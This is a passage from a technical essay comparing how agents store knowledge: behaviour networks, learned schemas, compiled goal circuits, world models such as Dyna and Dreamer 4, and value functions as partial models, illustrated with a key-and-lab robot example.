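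A behaviour network has no variables, so it can't have a module such as "get x", where x stands for whichever object matters now. Maes's partial answer, borrowed from Philip Agre and David Chapman, was to pick out objects by their role in the agent's situation, such as "the nearest doorway". This works when any doorway will do. Rhodes considers a robot with about 50 tools, which can't rely on "get the nearest tool" because it needs a hammer to pound a nail and a screwdriver to drive a screw. If finding, reaching and getting a tool each need a separate module for every tool, the robot has about 150 modules for three actions.

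Rhodes adds a small piece of memory that holds whichever tool the robot is attending to. He calls it a "pronome", a term from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. Each tool has one module that directs attention to it, and each action has one module that operates on the attended tool, so 53 modules replace 150. A newly discovered tool requires one new module instead of three. However, the robot must now satisfy the conditions in order, because if it gets the attended tool before attending to the hammer, it may get a screwdriver.

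Rhodes built this version and found it less robust when actions failed. The network keeps no record of what it has tried, so it would often repeat a failed action forever. When the activation levels had less inertia, it tended to switch back and forth between two solutions without carrying out either. This mostly doesn't happen in short tasks, but when a goal takes five or ten steps to achieve, activation has time to build up again in the failed module.

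Rhodes calls another problem the "dog in the manger". If the robot has no working way to get a hammer, the nail-pounding module can never run, but it still keeps the robot's attention on the hammer and blocks other modules from using the tool slot. He suggests weakening failed modules for a while and letting them slowly recover. He was still testing a solution to both problems when he wrote.

### Tyrrell's simulated animal

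The most demanding comparison of these mechanisms comes from Toby Tyrrell's doctoral thesis at Edinburgh. He simulated an animal that has to eat, drink, avoid getting too cold or too hot, clean itself, avoid predators and other hazards, return to its den by night, and find mates. It perceives its surroundings unreliably and can lose track of where it is. Tyrrell estimated the number of possible states at about 10^100. He scored each mechanism by how many times the animal mated before it died, averaged over about 1,650 runs with random starting conditions. He then repeated the tests in three altered environments, with changes to perception, navigation or movement. He gave each mechanism about the same amount of tuning.

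Besides a Maes network with 29 modules, Tyrrell tested a drive model and a model from the ethologist Konrad Lorenz. In the drive model, each need has a strength. The need to drink, for example, grows with thirst and grows further if water is close. The agent acts on its strongest need, using hand-written rules to choose the action. The rules for reproduction are to mate with a courted partner in the same square, otherwise court a receptive one there, otherwise approach one, and otherwise explore. Lorenz's model chooses actions in the same way but lets the strength of a need build up over time, like water filling a tank.

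| Mechanism | Average matings | Range across the four environments |
|---|---|---|
| Drive model | 6.23 | 3.29 to 8.78 |
| Lorenz's model | 2.71 | 1.40 to 4.58 |
| Maes's network | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.43 |

The drive model's rules are essentially a plan library. They store goals, conditions and actions but no consequences, and they did 25 times as well as a network that stored consequences too. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of each average was 0.15 or less.

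Tyrrell regarded comparisons of scores as fairly weak evidence, partly because he had to tune each mechanism by hand. He put more trust in tracing a failure to its cause. With Maes's original rules, the animal never cleaned itself or went to cover, because those modules had to share their activation with many others. Tyrrell removed the division by n, but modules that served several goals, such as drinking, were still at a disadvantage because of the division by m. When he removed the division by m from the goal and predecessor inputs, the animal approached food almost regardless of what else was happening. The three modules for eating different foods each passed activation back to "approach food", so the same hunger was counted three times.

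Simply restoring the division would be wrong, because "explore" receives activation from hunger, thirst and mating, which are separate needs and should add up. The links record what each action leads to, but activation is a single number. Once it has passed through one or two modules, the network has no record of which goal it came from, so it can't distinguish activation that should be divided from activation that should be added.

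Tyrrell's compromise between the two rules exposed another fault: the animal tended to approach water when food was right in front of it. Drinking was not yet possible, so approaching water and drinking passed activation to each other in every cycle. Eating was already possible and took part in no such exchange. Tyrrell worked through a simple case with two equal goals and found that, whatever the parameters, approaching water becomes more active than eating within five cycles. He attempted no further repair because it would have required a different mechanism.

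Tyrrell acknowledges Maes's reports that her network did well on problems more like those that planners solve. Simulating a life with a dozen competing needs is also an unusually hard case, and Tyrrell (1994), in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection*, calls the simulation "a rather severe test". It shows that an agent can store the consequences of its actions and still use them poorly, but I would not conclude from it that storing them is a mistake.

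*Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* (Bryson, 2000) reports that an agent with a hierarchy of reactive plans outperformed fully parallel mechanisms in Tyrrell's environment. While such an agent is attending to one strategy, actions from other strategies are unlikely to interfere. In a behaviour network, all modules compete all the time, so nothing limits this interference.

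### Schemas learned from experience

In the examples so far, a person wrote every link. Gary Drescher's *Made-Up Minds* (1991) describes a program that learns its own links, inspired by Jean Piaget's account of how infants come to understand the world. Its units, called schemas, each predict that a particular action in a particular context will have a particular result. A schema doesn't specify whether to take the action, and it contains no goal. The program chose schemas partly for the value of their results and partly to explore, and it could chain them together to reach a goal.

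The program starts with one bare schema for each action, with an empty context and result. It then looks for results by comparing how often each observable feature changes after the action with how often it changes without it. Suppose our robot tries to unlock a locked door equally often in each of the six combinations of location and key. The door unlocks in one try out of six and never unlocks without the action, so the program creates a new schema with "door unlocked" as the result.

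This schema is unreliable, so the program looks for features that make success more likely. Unlocking works in half of the tries in the hall and never elsewhere, so the program creates a schema with "in the hall" as its context. In the hall, unlocking works exactly when the agent holds the key. Adding "key held" to the context gives a schema that never fails, and its context, action and result match the statement about unlocking that a programmer would have written.

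The method adds one condition at a time, so a condition must make a difference by itself to be added. If a button worked only when exactly one of two switches was up, and the program met all four settings equally often, neither switch alone would seem to matter.

There are also conditions the program can't observe. If the lock sometimes jams for an hour, unlocking will fail several times in a row and then succeed several times in a row for no visible reason. Drescher's program responds to such runs by inventing a new feature to represent the unknown condition that makes the schema work. It can then learn when that condition is likely to hold. Drescher thought infants might use this process to form the idea of an object that is still there when nobody is looking at it.

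He demonstrated the program in a very small simulated world with a hand, a movable gaze and a few objects. It learned how its movements changed what it saw and felt, began to connect sight with touch, and took some first steps towards representing objects that were out of view. He did not compare it with a rival method. The program needed a computer with thousands of processors because it kept statistics on every pairing of a schema with a feature.

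### Goals compiled into circuits

Leslie Kaelbling and Stanley Rosenschein wanted robots that respond at once, without searching for a plan or waiting for activation to spread, so in *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990) they do the reasoning in advance. A compiler takes a goal and a set of rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and produces a circuit that connects what the robot perceives to what it does. For the goal of being in the lab, the circuit could be our robot's 12-entry policy, grouped into five tests with one action each.

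The circuit has no symbols for goals or facts, so the researchers define what the robot knows by correspondence. A part x of the machine carries the information that p, written K(x, p), if p is true in every possible state of the world in which x has its present value. If a wire is on only when the lab door is locked, then while it is on, it carries the information that the door is locked.

This definition is stricter than mutual information, because a single possible exception breaks it. If the wire could stay on after a colleague quietly unlocked the door, it would never carry the information that the door is locked, even when the door was locked. But the bare outline on the shelf still carries the information that the key was taken, as long as nothing else could have produced it. The definition helps engineers describe what a signal guarantees, but it doesn't distinguish the robot from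 the shelf, because both can carry information.

Kaelbling and Rosenschein define goals in the same terms. They posit one fixed overall goal, N for "Nirvana", and say that x has the goal p if x carries the information that p implies N. It follows that if a robot has the goal q and carries the information that p would bring about q, it also has p as a subgoal. Oddly, this definition gives every machine the goal of making a contradiction true, because a contradiction implies everything. They note this and set it aside as trivial.

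The compiler, called Gapps, turns each goal into a list of conditions, each with an action that suits the goal when the condition holds. When there are two goals, it combines every entry in one list with every entry in the other and keeps the combinations whose actions are compatible. For example, a robot can talk while it drives, but it can't drive in two directions at once. If the robot wants both a hammer and a saw, and they are in different rooms, there may be no compatible combination. To handle this, the researchers add a special rule that makes the robot go for the closer tool first and then hold on to it while fetching the other.

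The designer can also rank goals. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must avoid crashing and move a block to another room, preferably without bothering anyone. It normally pushes the block itself. If the block is stuck in a corner, where pushing would mean hitting a wall, the robot drops the least important goal and asks a person to move the block. Once the block is clear, the robot goes back to pushing. The compiler works out these priorities before the robot starts, so the robot only has to find a condition that is true.

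For harder problems, the researchers suggest running a planner alongside the circuit. The robot takes the first step of a plan if it has one, heads roughly in the right direction if time is short, and otherwise waits. They report using Gapps in a variety of robots but give no test results.

The hammer-and-saw rule would not settle our robot's earlier conflict, in which it stands outside the unlocked lab and wants to be inside with the key, but the key is still in the store. The lab is closer, so the robot would enter it and then try to fetch the key without leaving. No action can do this, so the circuit would put out an error signal. In a more general version of the rule, the designer has to specify which goal is better to pursue first, and a designer who has worked out that the key should come first can build in that order. The circuit would then make the right choice, but only the designer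 would know the facts that justify it.

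## The case that knowledge is a model of the world

The designer can't build the right order into the robot's circuit without knowing what each action would do. For example, entering the lab doesn't bring the key any closer, and entering with the key doesn't make the robot drop it. On the world-model account, knowledge consists of facts like these, held as predictions that don't depend on the agent's goal.

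Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, gave an early statement of the view in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions. The organism could then try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose.

Craik divided prediction into three steps. An engineer, for example, translates a planned bridge into numbers or other symbols, derives further symbols from them by reasoning, and translates the result back by building the bridge. Machines can do the same. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers, adds up oscillations of different frequencies much as a tide does, though it looks nothing like the sea. For Craik, a model is any physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates, meaning that it works in the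 same way in the respects that matter at the time. A model is useful because it is cheaper, faster or more convenient than the real thing. The designers of the *Queen Mary* tested a model ship in a tank because trying out hulls at full size would have been too expensive.

He offered this as a hypothesis about the brain and admitted that the physiological evidence was scanty. He also expected every model to break down somewhere, because it differs from what it imitates.

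### Representing the present and predicting what actions do

Definitions of a world model have since multiplied. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. That would include a single memory cell recording that the lab door is locked. The thesis that knowledge is a model of the world rivals the link account only if "model" has the narrower sense used by Richens and colleagues, in which a model predicts the effects of actions.

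Working out the present state can require such predictions. Suppose the key turns the lock eight times in ten, and the robot can't feel whether it has turned. After one attempt, the chance that the door is unlocked is 0.8. If a sensor that is right nine times in ten then indicates "unlocked", Bayes' rule raises the chance to (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.97. This estimate describes only the present, but the 0.8 used to calculate it came from the transition function.

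A network can also predict the future without predicting the effects of actions. If it is trained on enough video of the hall, it may learn that a robot holding the key at the lab door will soon be inside. It can't predict what would happen if the robot walked away, because no robot in the video did. Zhu notes that such predictors average over the behaviour in their data, which limits their use for planning.

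In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) raises a more basic doubt about what a world model is. Many people define it as a generative model of observations, meaning one that can produce likely sequences of them. Ngo compares this to defining a parliament as a generative model of laws, which leaves out the interesting part, the disagreement and bargaining that lead to the laws. A world model may similarly consist of many partial models that sometimes conflict, and a good theory would explain how they settle on one prediction. Ngo offers no replacement definition and admits to not knowing what a world model is.

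Ngo's doubt also applies to defining a world model as an approximation of the transition function, since that definition covers only inputs and outputs. A printed tide table could give exactly the same figures as Kelvin's machine. By Craik's definition only the machine is a model, because it combines oscillations as the sea does. If a new harbour wall weakened one of those oscillations, an engineer could adjust one part of the machine but would have to recalculate the whole table. The two are equally useful for predicting tomorrow's tide, so whether Ngo's doubt matters depends on what we want the definition for.

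### From predictions to a choice

The simplest way to choose an action using a model is forward search. From its starting state in the hall, the robot looks up what each of its five actions would do. Only going to the store leads to a new state, so it looks up the five actions from there. Taking the key leads to another new state, and the search continues until the robot finds an action that would take it to the lab. By then it has looked up 25 entries, five actions in each of five states, and it can read off the route. Only one of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences of five actions works, and the robot finds it quickly because it never searches from the same state twice.

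When results depend on chance, no fixed sequence is sure to work, and the robot needs a choice for every state it might end up in. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, provides one:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. V(s) is the value of state s, R is the reward for a step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P̂ is the agent's estimate of the transition function, which it can learn by counting. If unlocking has worked in eight of ten tries, the estimate is 0.8.

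Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for entering the lab, which ends the task, and γ is 0.9. It starts with every value at zero and applies the equation to all states repeatedly. If the lock is reliable, the first pass gives a value of 1 to being in the hall with the door unlocked. The second gives 0.9 to being in the hall with the key and the door still locked. By the fifth pass, the starting state has a value of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. If the lock is unreliable, the value of being in the hall with the key and the door still locked is instead the solution of V = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V), which is about 0.88. In each state, the robot takes the action that gives the maximum. A new goal would change R but not P̂.

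### Dyna

Applying the equation to every state is impractical in a large world. Richard Sutton's Dyna systems, from 1990, apply it a little at a time. In the first version that Sutton describes in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, the agent takes an action in the world and uses the result to update its world model, value function and policy. It then has k imaginary experiences. In each, it picks a state and an action, gets the next state and reward from the model, and updates its value function and policy as if the experience were real.

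Sutton tested this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward only at the goal. With k = 0, the agent learned by trial and error alone, and each early trip to the goal taught it about one more step of the route. Halfway through its second trip, it had learned only the final step. By the same point, the agent with k = 100 had worked out what to do across much of the maze, and it generally followed the shortest path by its fourth trip.

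Imagined trials save real ones only where the model is already right. In another experiment, Sutton let three Dyna agents learn a long route for 3,000 steps and then opened a shortcut. Two of them never found it, because their models still contained a wall there and imagined trials could not correct the error. The third received a bonus for trying actions it had not tried for a long time, proportional to the square root of the time elapsed. It found the shortcut, but it earned slightly less reward before the shortcut opened.

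### Dreamer and Minecraft

Dreamer, a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, applies the same idea to video. The latest is Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, taught to play the building game Minecraft from recordings alone. Training has three phases:

1. One network learns to compress video frames, and another learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions. The data are 2,541 hours of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard inputs.
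2. The researchers add an input that specifies one of 20 tasks. The network learns to imitate what players did in successful recordings and to predict the reward for each task.
3. The policy practises in imagination. From a recorded moment, it picks an action, the model generates the next frame, and the two continue in turn to produce a "rollout". The network estimates the rewards along the way and the value of whatever comes after the rollout ends. Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behaviour.

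The agent doesn't play the real game until the test, when it starts with nothing in a new world and has 60 minutes to find a diamond. Experienced людей take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Across 1,000 attempts, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% and an iron one in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. The best competing agent, a policy built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in imagination helped most with the hardest items.

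Hafner and colleagues also found that the model needed few recorded actions. When they trained it on all the video but only 100 hours of actions, it achieved 85% of the improvement that the full set of actions brought on one measure of image accuracy. The model therefore learned most of what it knew about the game from the video, and needed comparatively little data to connect that knowledge to the controls.

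A rival design, Mirror, has since overtaken Dreamer 4 at getting diamonds. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* that Mirror gets them nearly eight times as often when it learns from recordings. Mirror's video planner takes a task and the recent frames and generates what an expert player would see next. A second network then infers which action leads from the present frame to the planned one. The planner's predictions depend on the task and not on any proposed action, so it is not a world model in the narrow sense. The second network ignores the task and does store what actions do, but in reverse, since it maps a change to the action that produces it. Mirror's result counts against the view that the best agents must predict the outcome of each candidate action. But the comparison isn't a clean test of the two designs, because Mirror's planner has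 14 billion parameters and Dreamer 4 has two billion.

Agents have also gone beyond collecting diamonds. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four general-purpose coding agents the goal of killing the Ender Dragon, which completes the game. The agents had diamonds within two hours and killed the dragon in just over 27 hours, after dying 605 times. They had no separately trained simulator of Minecraft. Their task was quite different from Dreamer's, though, because they wrote programs and read text instead of pressing keys and watching a screen.

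### Keeping facts apart from goals

The robot can use one table of predictions for every goal, because only the test that ends its search has to change. Dreamer 4 similarly uses one model for all 20 tasks. This generality has limits in practice. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) points out that Dreamer 3 kept the same settings across Atari games but learned a separate model for each.

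Another reason to keep goals out of the predictions is that an agent whose expectations depend on what it wants is prone to wishful thinking. In Dreamer 4, the policy and the reward estimates can read the task input, but the predictions of future frames cannot. Hafner and colleagues call this crucial. Otherwise the model might learn from recordings of successful miners that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to get them. While adding the tasks, the researchers also trained the frame predictions only on unselected recordings, so that the predictions would not become too optimistic.

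Ngo separates goals from world models less sharply. He proposes a "goal-model", which is the same type of thing as a world model but represents how the agent wants the world to be. Both predict observations and actions, and they differ mainly in emphasis. This may describe some minds well, but it lacks a safeguard that Dreamer's designers deliberately included.

Predictions also make errors easier to trace. If the robot predicts that the door will be unlocked and finds it locked, it can identify which entry to correct. A bad estimate in a Q-learning table is harder to trace, because the fault could lie in the reward or in any later step. But a full link also includes a consequence that can turn out false, so this argument for models is stronger against value functions and plain policies than against links.

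### When stored responses run out

Storing responses works well as long as new situations resemble old ones. In *What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* (2022), Thane Ruthenis tries to identify when it stops working. Ruthenis considers an agent that can store a limited number of situations, each paired with a good action, and assumes that similar situations mostly call for similar actions. The agent can handle a new situation if it is close enough to a stored one. If most situations in the environment are too far from all the stored ones, the agent does better to estimate the actual state of the world and compute a response to that. Ruthenis concludes that training or evolution will then push the agent towards modelling its environment.

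Stored responses can cover a huge number of situations if the differences between them don't affect what the robot should do. Twenty more doors in the robot's building would give over a million combinations of locked and unlocked, but if none of them is on the way to the lab, the old responses still work for every combination. If the robot had to pass through several of those doors, with keys scattered behind others, a small difference between two situations could call for a different action, and the stored responses would soon fail to cover them all.

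The argument is less formal than the proof by Richens and colleagues, and Ruthenis is unsure what measure of distance would make its main assumption true. The model it requires is also only an estimate of the present state. The agent still has to get from that estimate to an action, and Ruthenis allows that this step might work more like a calculator than like a search for a way to reach a goal.

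*Convergence Towards World-Models*, another 2022 essay by Ruthenis, gives a better reason to predict. If an action affects the reward directly, the agent needs to know little else. If the effect passes through a chain of other variables, anything that interferes with the chain can change which action is best. For example, whether the robot should fetch the key depends on whether a colleague will unlock the door in the meantime. The more remote the reward, the more of the world the agent has to take into account, unless many of the influences cancel out. In the essay, agents with models still use stored responses, but the conditions of these rules of thumb can refer to predicted events as well as present ones, as in "if the door will still be locked, fetch the key".

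### Irrelevant detail

A model that predicts everything uses capacity on details that don't matter. Dreamer 3 learns by reconstructing images, so it may use much of its capacity on moving leaves and miss a small object that the agent needs. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes a version that predicts its own compact description of the next state and never reconstructs the image. The team's announcement, Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), reports that this version matched the original on Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game, where earlier attempts without reconstruction had fallen short. Matching the original on one small game is modest evidence, but it suggests that a world model need not predict pixels.

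A network that drops too much detail can end up giving every situation the same description, which makes its next description perfectly predictable but useless. Zhu therefore asks for descriptions that are "control sufficient", meaning that an agent relying on them can do as well as one with access to its full history. But what an agent needs to do well depends on its goals. The robot can ignore the colour of the lab door until someone asks it to find the blue one. Designers who trim a model to fit certain tasks make it more efficient but less general. MuZero goes furthest in this direction, modelling only what it needs to choose good moves.

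### Small errors over long rollouts

The most serious practical objection is that errors compound, because each imagined step starts from the result of the previous one. If a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each next frame right and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of still being right after imagining a minute of Minecraft, at 20 frames per second, is 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 30%. After the 20 minutes it takes to find a diamond, the chance is practically zero.

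Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, put a limit on the damage. Let J be the total reward that a policy would earn in the real world, with later rewards discounted by γ, and Ĵ the total that it would earn in the model. For worlds without chance, they prove that

|J − Ĵ| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

Here ε_rew is the model's largest error in predicting a reward, and ε_dyn is its largest error in predicting the next state. The three L's measure how much a small difference in the input can change the reward (L_r), the chosen action (L_π) or the next state (L_f). The bound holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1.

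If γ = 0.9, L_r = 1 and L_π = 0.1, the bound multiplies errors about reward by 10. It multiplies errors about the next state by about 20 if L_f is 0.5, 91 if it is 0.9, and 990 if it is 1. When L_f is just above 1.01, the bound no longer applies. Locks are a problem here, because a key that is a millimetre out of place may not turn at all. But the bound describes the worst case. Timor and colleagues checked it in 525 simulated set-ups, and in the median one it was about 65 times larger than the actual gap.

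Designers mostly limit model errors by keeping imagined sequences short and returning often to real data. Dreamer 4 starts its rollouts from recorded moments and uses value estimates to predict the rewards after each rollout ends. It also adds a little noise to the earlier frames when generating a new one, which makes it less sensitive to small flaws in its own output. Even so, its imagined worlds stay consistent only over about 9.6 seconds of context. Mirror makes each new plan from frames the agent has actually seen, so errors in one plan don't carry over into the next. In model-predictive control, a standard engineering method, the agent plans several steps, takes only the first, and plans again from what it observes.

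How accurate a model needs to be also depends on what it is used for. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes robots that rehearse old tasks in imagination to avoid forgetting them. One model's imagined rollouts of a simulated task often didn't reach a successful end, but they were still useful for rehearsal. For learning new tasks entirely in imagination, the researchers used a model that followed real events more closely.

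### A model is not yet a choice

An agent with a world model also needs a separate procedure for turning the model's predictions into choices, and much of the agent's skill can lie in that procedure. Anyone who knows the rules of chess has a perfect model of what each move does to the board. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 600 trillion possible sequences of ten moves, so the rules alone don't make anyone a good player. A grandmaster and a beginner can share this model, yet most of us would say that the grandmaster knows more about chess. A defender of the thesis can reply that the grandmaster has only worked out more of what the rules imply, and the entry *World model* does treat planning or search as a separate source of an agent's capabilities. But "working out what the rules imply" is a strained description of what a grandmaster does in years of study.

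An agent doesn't have to plan with its model each time it chooses an action. Zhu distinguishes planning while acting from using the model beforehand to train a policy, as Dreamer does. When Dreamer 4 plays Minecraft after this training, its policy picks each action directly from the network's representation of the current situation, without generating imagined futures.

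## Stored forms that are partly links and partly model

Dreamer 4's practice in imagination thus converts a world model into a policy. A third position on what knowledge consists of starts from such conversions. On this view, links and models are the ends of a range, and agents or their designers can convert knowledge from one form to another, though doing so requires more storage or computation, or makes the knowledge less general.

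### Operators searched from either end

The locked-lab robot's five STRIPS operators act as a model when the robot searches forward from its present state, and as links when it chains backward from the goal. Planners call the backward procedure regression. Each step produces a condition and an action to take when it holds:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| in the hall, door unlocked | enter lab |
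| door unlocked | go to hall |
| in the hall, key held | unlock |
| key held | go to hall |
| in the store, key not held | take key |
| in the hall, key not held | go to store |

If the robot stops once it is in the lab and otherwise follows the highest row whose condition is true, it does what the 12-entry policy does in every state. Planning backward for one goal has therefore converted the operators into a policy. The rows are short because regression works with partial descriptions such as "key held", which covers six states.

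The rows don't include the effects of the actions. Each action below the top row is meant to make the condition of some higher row true. A robot that also stored this purpose would have complete links from goal to condition, action and consequence, but only for one goal. To bring the key back to the hall, it would have to return to the operators and chain backward again.

### Learning a model and unfolding it from the goal

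*Agential AI for Integrated Continual Learning, Deliberative Behavior, and Comprehensible Models* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes a system that learns something like these operators and then uses them by working backward from the goal. Its learning component, Modelleyen, receives a list of statements that are each true or false, including which action the agent has just taken, and tries to explain every change in their truth values.

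Modelleyen starts with too many conditions and removes some, whereas Drescher's schema program started with empty conditions and added to them. Suppose the lab door first unlocks when the robot is in the hall, holds the key and has just tried to unlock the door, and the corridor light happens to be on. Modelleyen stores all four facts as conditions. If the door later unlocks with the light off, Modelleyen removes the light from the conditions. The first time all the conditions hold but the door stays locked, the program lists everything else that was true as a possible obstacle, and later prunes this list in a similar way.

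Deleting the light from the list of conditions preserves what the program learned earlier, because the first case still meets the conditions that remain. *A Proposal for Networks Capable of Continual Learning* (2025), by the same researchers, proves that such changes preserve a unit's responses to past cases, except when the unit first acquires its list of obstacles. Units in ordinary neural networks lack this guarantee, because adjusting a weight to fit a new case can change the output for old ones. In exchange, Modelleyen needs more computation.

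The planning component, Planlayan, builds an "action network" backward from the goal. It adds whatever could bring about each required change, including alternatives, until it reaches facts that are already true. It then picks at random from the useful actions that the agent can take immediately.

In the main test, the agent acted randomly for 4,000 steps in a small artificial world with 20 actions, and only then received a goal. The average time to reach the goal fell from 98.1 steps to 7.28 without further training. When the researchers added two facts that became true at random, the average fell only to 22.33, and results varied widely between trials. The researchers compared the system only with random behaviour, so the test doesn't show how it ranks against other planners. It does show an agent learning without a goal, as supporters of the world-model account recommend, and then expanding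 what it has learned into paths from a goal to actions.

The unfolded network includes every path back to the present, which would make it unmanageable in a large world. Planlayan also went through unnecessary loops when a fact could become false in two ways and only one had the right side effect. Erden and Faltings suggest evaluating the full consequences of each path, which amounts to adding some forward prediction.

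They also demonstrate a third component, which compares the alternative paths, keeps the steps common to all of them as subgoals, and stores the stretches in between as smaller policies. An agent could reuse these whenever the same starting condition and goal came up, though theirs does not yet do so.

### Goals that are one step away

A value function can be a model too. Take a goal-conditioned value function Q(s, a, g), which estimates how well action a in state s serves goal g. Let every goal be a single state, and let the robot succeed only if it is in that state after its next action. The reward is then 1 if s′ = g and 0 otherwise. Nothing later counts, so γ = 0 and the Bellman equation reduces to

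Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [1 if s′ = g, otherwise 0] = P(g | s, a)

Every term in the sum except the one for g is zero. For example, suppose the lock works eight times in ten, and the robot is in the hall with the key and the door locked. The value of unlocking is 0.8 if the goal is to be there with the door unlocked, and 0.2 if the goal is to be there with the door still locked. With 12 states, five actions and 12 goals, the function contains 720 numbers, which are the probabilities of the transition function.

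We can also read each number as a link from a goal to an action under a condition, where the goal is the consequence. For goals one step away, a complete set of these links with their probabilities is therefore a world model.

A policy keeps much less. It stores which action came out best, but not the probabilities that made it best. If the goal is to have the door unlocked, the policy's entry for the hall with the key is "unlock" whether the lock works eight times in ten or only one time in ten, because no other action would help. The theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that policies for many goals can jointly contain more, but we can't recover the lock's reliability from this one entry.

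Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018) built a learning method on a similar connection in *Temporal Difference Models*. Their reward is minus the distance between the next state and the goal, so a value of zero means that the action leads exactly to the goal. The value function also takes as input τ, the number of further steps allowed. At τ = 0 the function is a model, and at larger τ it estimates how close the agent can get to the goal in that time if it tries.

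This lets a planner skip intermediate states. With τ = 4, our robot could work out that going to the store is compatible with being in the lab after five actions, without computing where it would be in between. But the calculation leaves out anything that matters on the way, such as a wet floor in the store. In simulated control tasks, the method needed much less experience than model-free methods and eventually performed better than purely model-based ones.

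### Recovering a model from long-term values

Most value functions cover more than one step, so they mix the result of an action with the results of later ones. If the robot can keep trying the lock and γ is 0.9, the value of unlocking for the goal of an unlocked door rises from 0.8 to about 0.98, because a failed attempt can still lead to success. Anyone who knows that the robot will keep trying can recover the 0.8 from this value.

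With only one goal, this may be impossible. Suppose the lock is reliable and the only goal is to enter the lab. If the robot is in the hall with the key and the door is unlocked, going to the store has a value of 0.81, so the action leads to a state two steps from the lab. Being in the store with the door unlocked is two steps away, but so is being in the hall with the key and the door locked again. The value doesn't show which of these states the action leads to.

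Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, work out when an agent's values do determine the transition function. For each goal,

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

If we know the values, the rewards r and the policy, only the probabilities are unknown. Each goal gives one equation for each state and action. When the results of actions are random, our robot has 12 unknown probabilities per state and action, so 12 suitably different goals are enough to find them. If we already know that unlocking has only two possible results, one suitable goal is enough to find how likely each is. Adding more policies or discount factors for a single goal does not help in general.

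In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards. "Be in the lab" is an exception because it gives several states the same value. Adding a slightly different random reward to each state would make their values differ. The difference between 0.8100 and 0.8103 might then show whether going to the store relocks the door. This would be information about the lock, but small errors in the values could easily destroy it, and the robot would have no reason to look at the last digit except to break a tie.

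Letcher and colleagues recover the model by a method called P-learning. It starts with a guess at the transition function, calculates the values that guess implies, and adjusts the guess until those values match the agent's. They tested the method on an agent that had learned to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's values were only roughly right, but the recovered model was very accurate. They then trained new policies entirely inside this model for three new goals, including a target velocity, and these policies were close to optimal in the actual simulation. The original agent had values only for positions, so it could not have pursued a velocity without this extra work.

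### The successor representation

Peter Dayan proposed another intermediate form in 1993. The successor representation stores how much time the agent can expect to spend in each state from now on, with later visits counting for less. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the agent's current policy and I is the identity matrix, then

M = I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s. For the robot following its lab policy, with a reliable lock and γ = 0.9, the row for the starting state contains 1 for that state and 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66 for the next four states on the route. The entry for being in the lab with the key, where the robot stays, is 5.90.

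To find the policy's value under a new set of rewards, the robot multiplies each entry by the reward for being in that state and adds the results. Suppose it starts to receive a reward of 1 for every moment in the store. It passes through two store states, so it can calculate the value as 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 without simulating anything.

But this is the value of continuing with the old policy, which leaves the store as soon as the robot has the key. Going to the store and staying there would be worth 9. M correctly predicts what will happen if the robot behaves as before, but it contains no record of what would happen if the robot did something else. Psychologists' revaluation tests rely on this kind of limitation.

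Inverting the formula gives the exact transitions under the policy, P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ. This tells us the results of 12 of the 60 state-action pairs, one for each state. If the policy had chosen among all five actions at random, the recovered matrix would average over their results. From the starting state, it would show a one-in-five chance of moving to the store and a four-in-five chance of staying put, but we could not tell from it which action moves the robot.

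A larger version stores expected visits separately for each first action, which takes 720 numbers. Together with the policy, these numbers determine the full transition function. They are also a single policy's values for the goals of being in each state. Letcher and colleagues' proof therefore covers this case, and it shows that with one fixed policy the equations always have a unique solution.

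Successor features extend the idea to large worlds by predicting features of states instead of the states themselves. This works when the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Letcher and colleagues point out that this restriction excludes some ordinary goals, such as finding the shortest path to the nearer of two places.

### Models that predict only what affects the choice

For planning, it may not matter that different transition functions can produce the same values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a way to economise. They compare models by their effect on the Bellman update,

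T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)]

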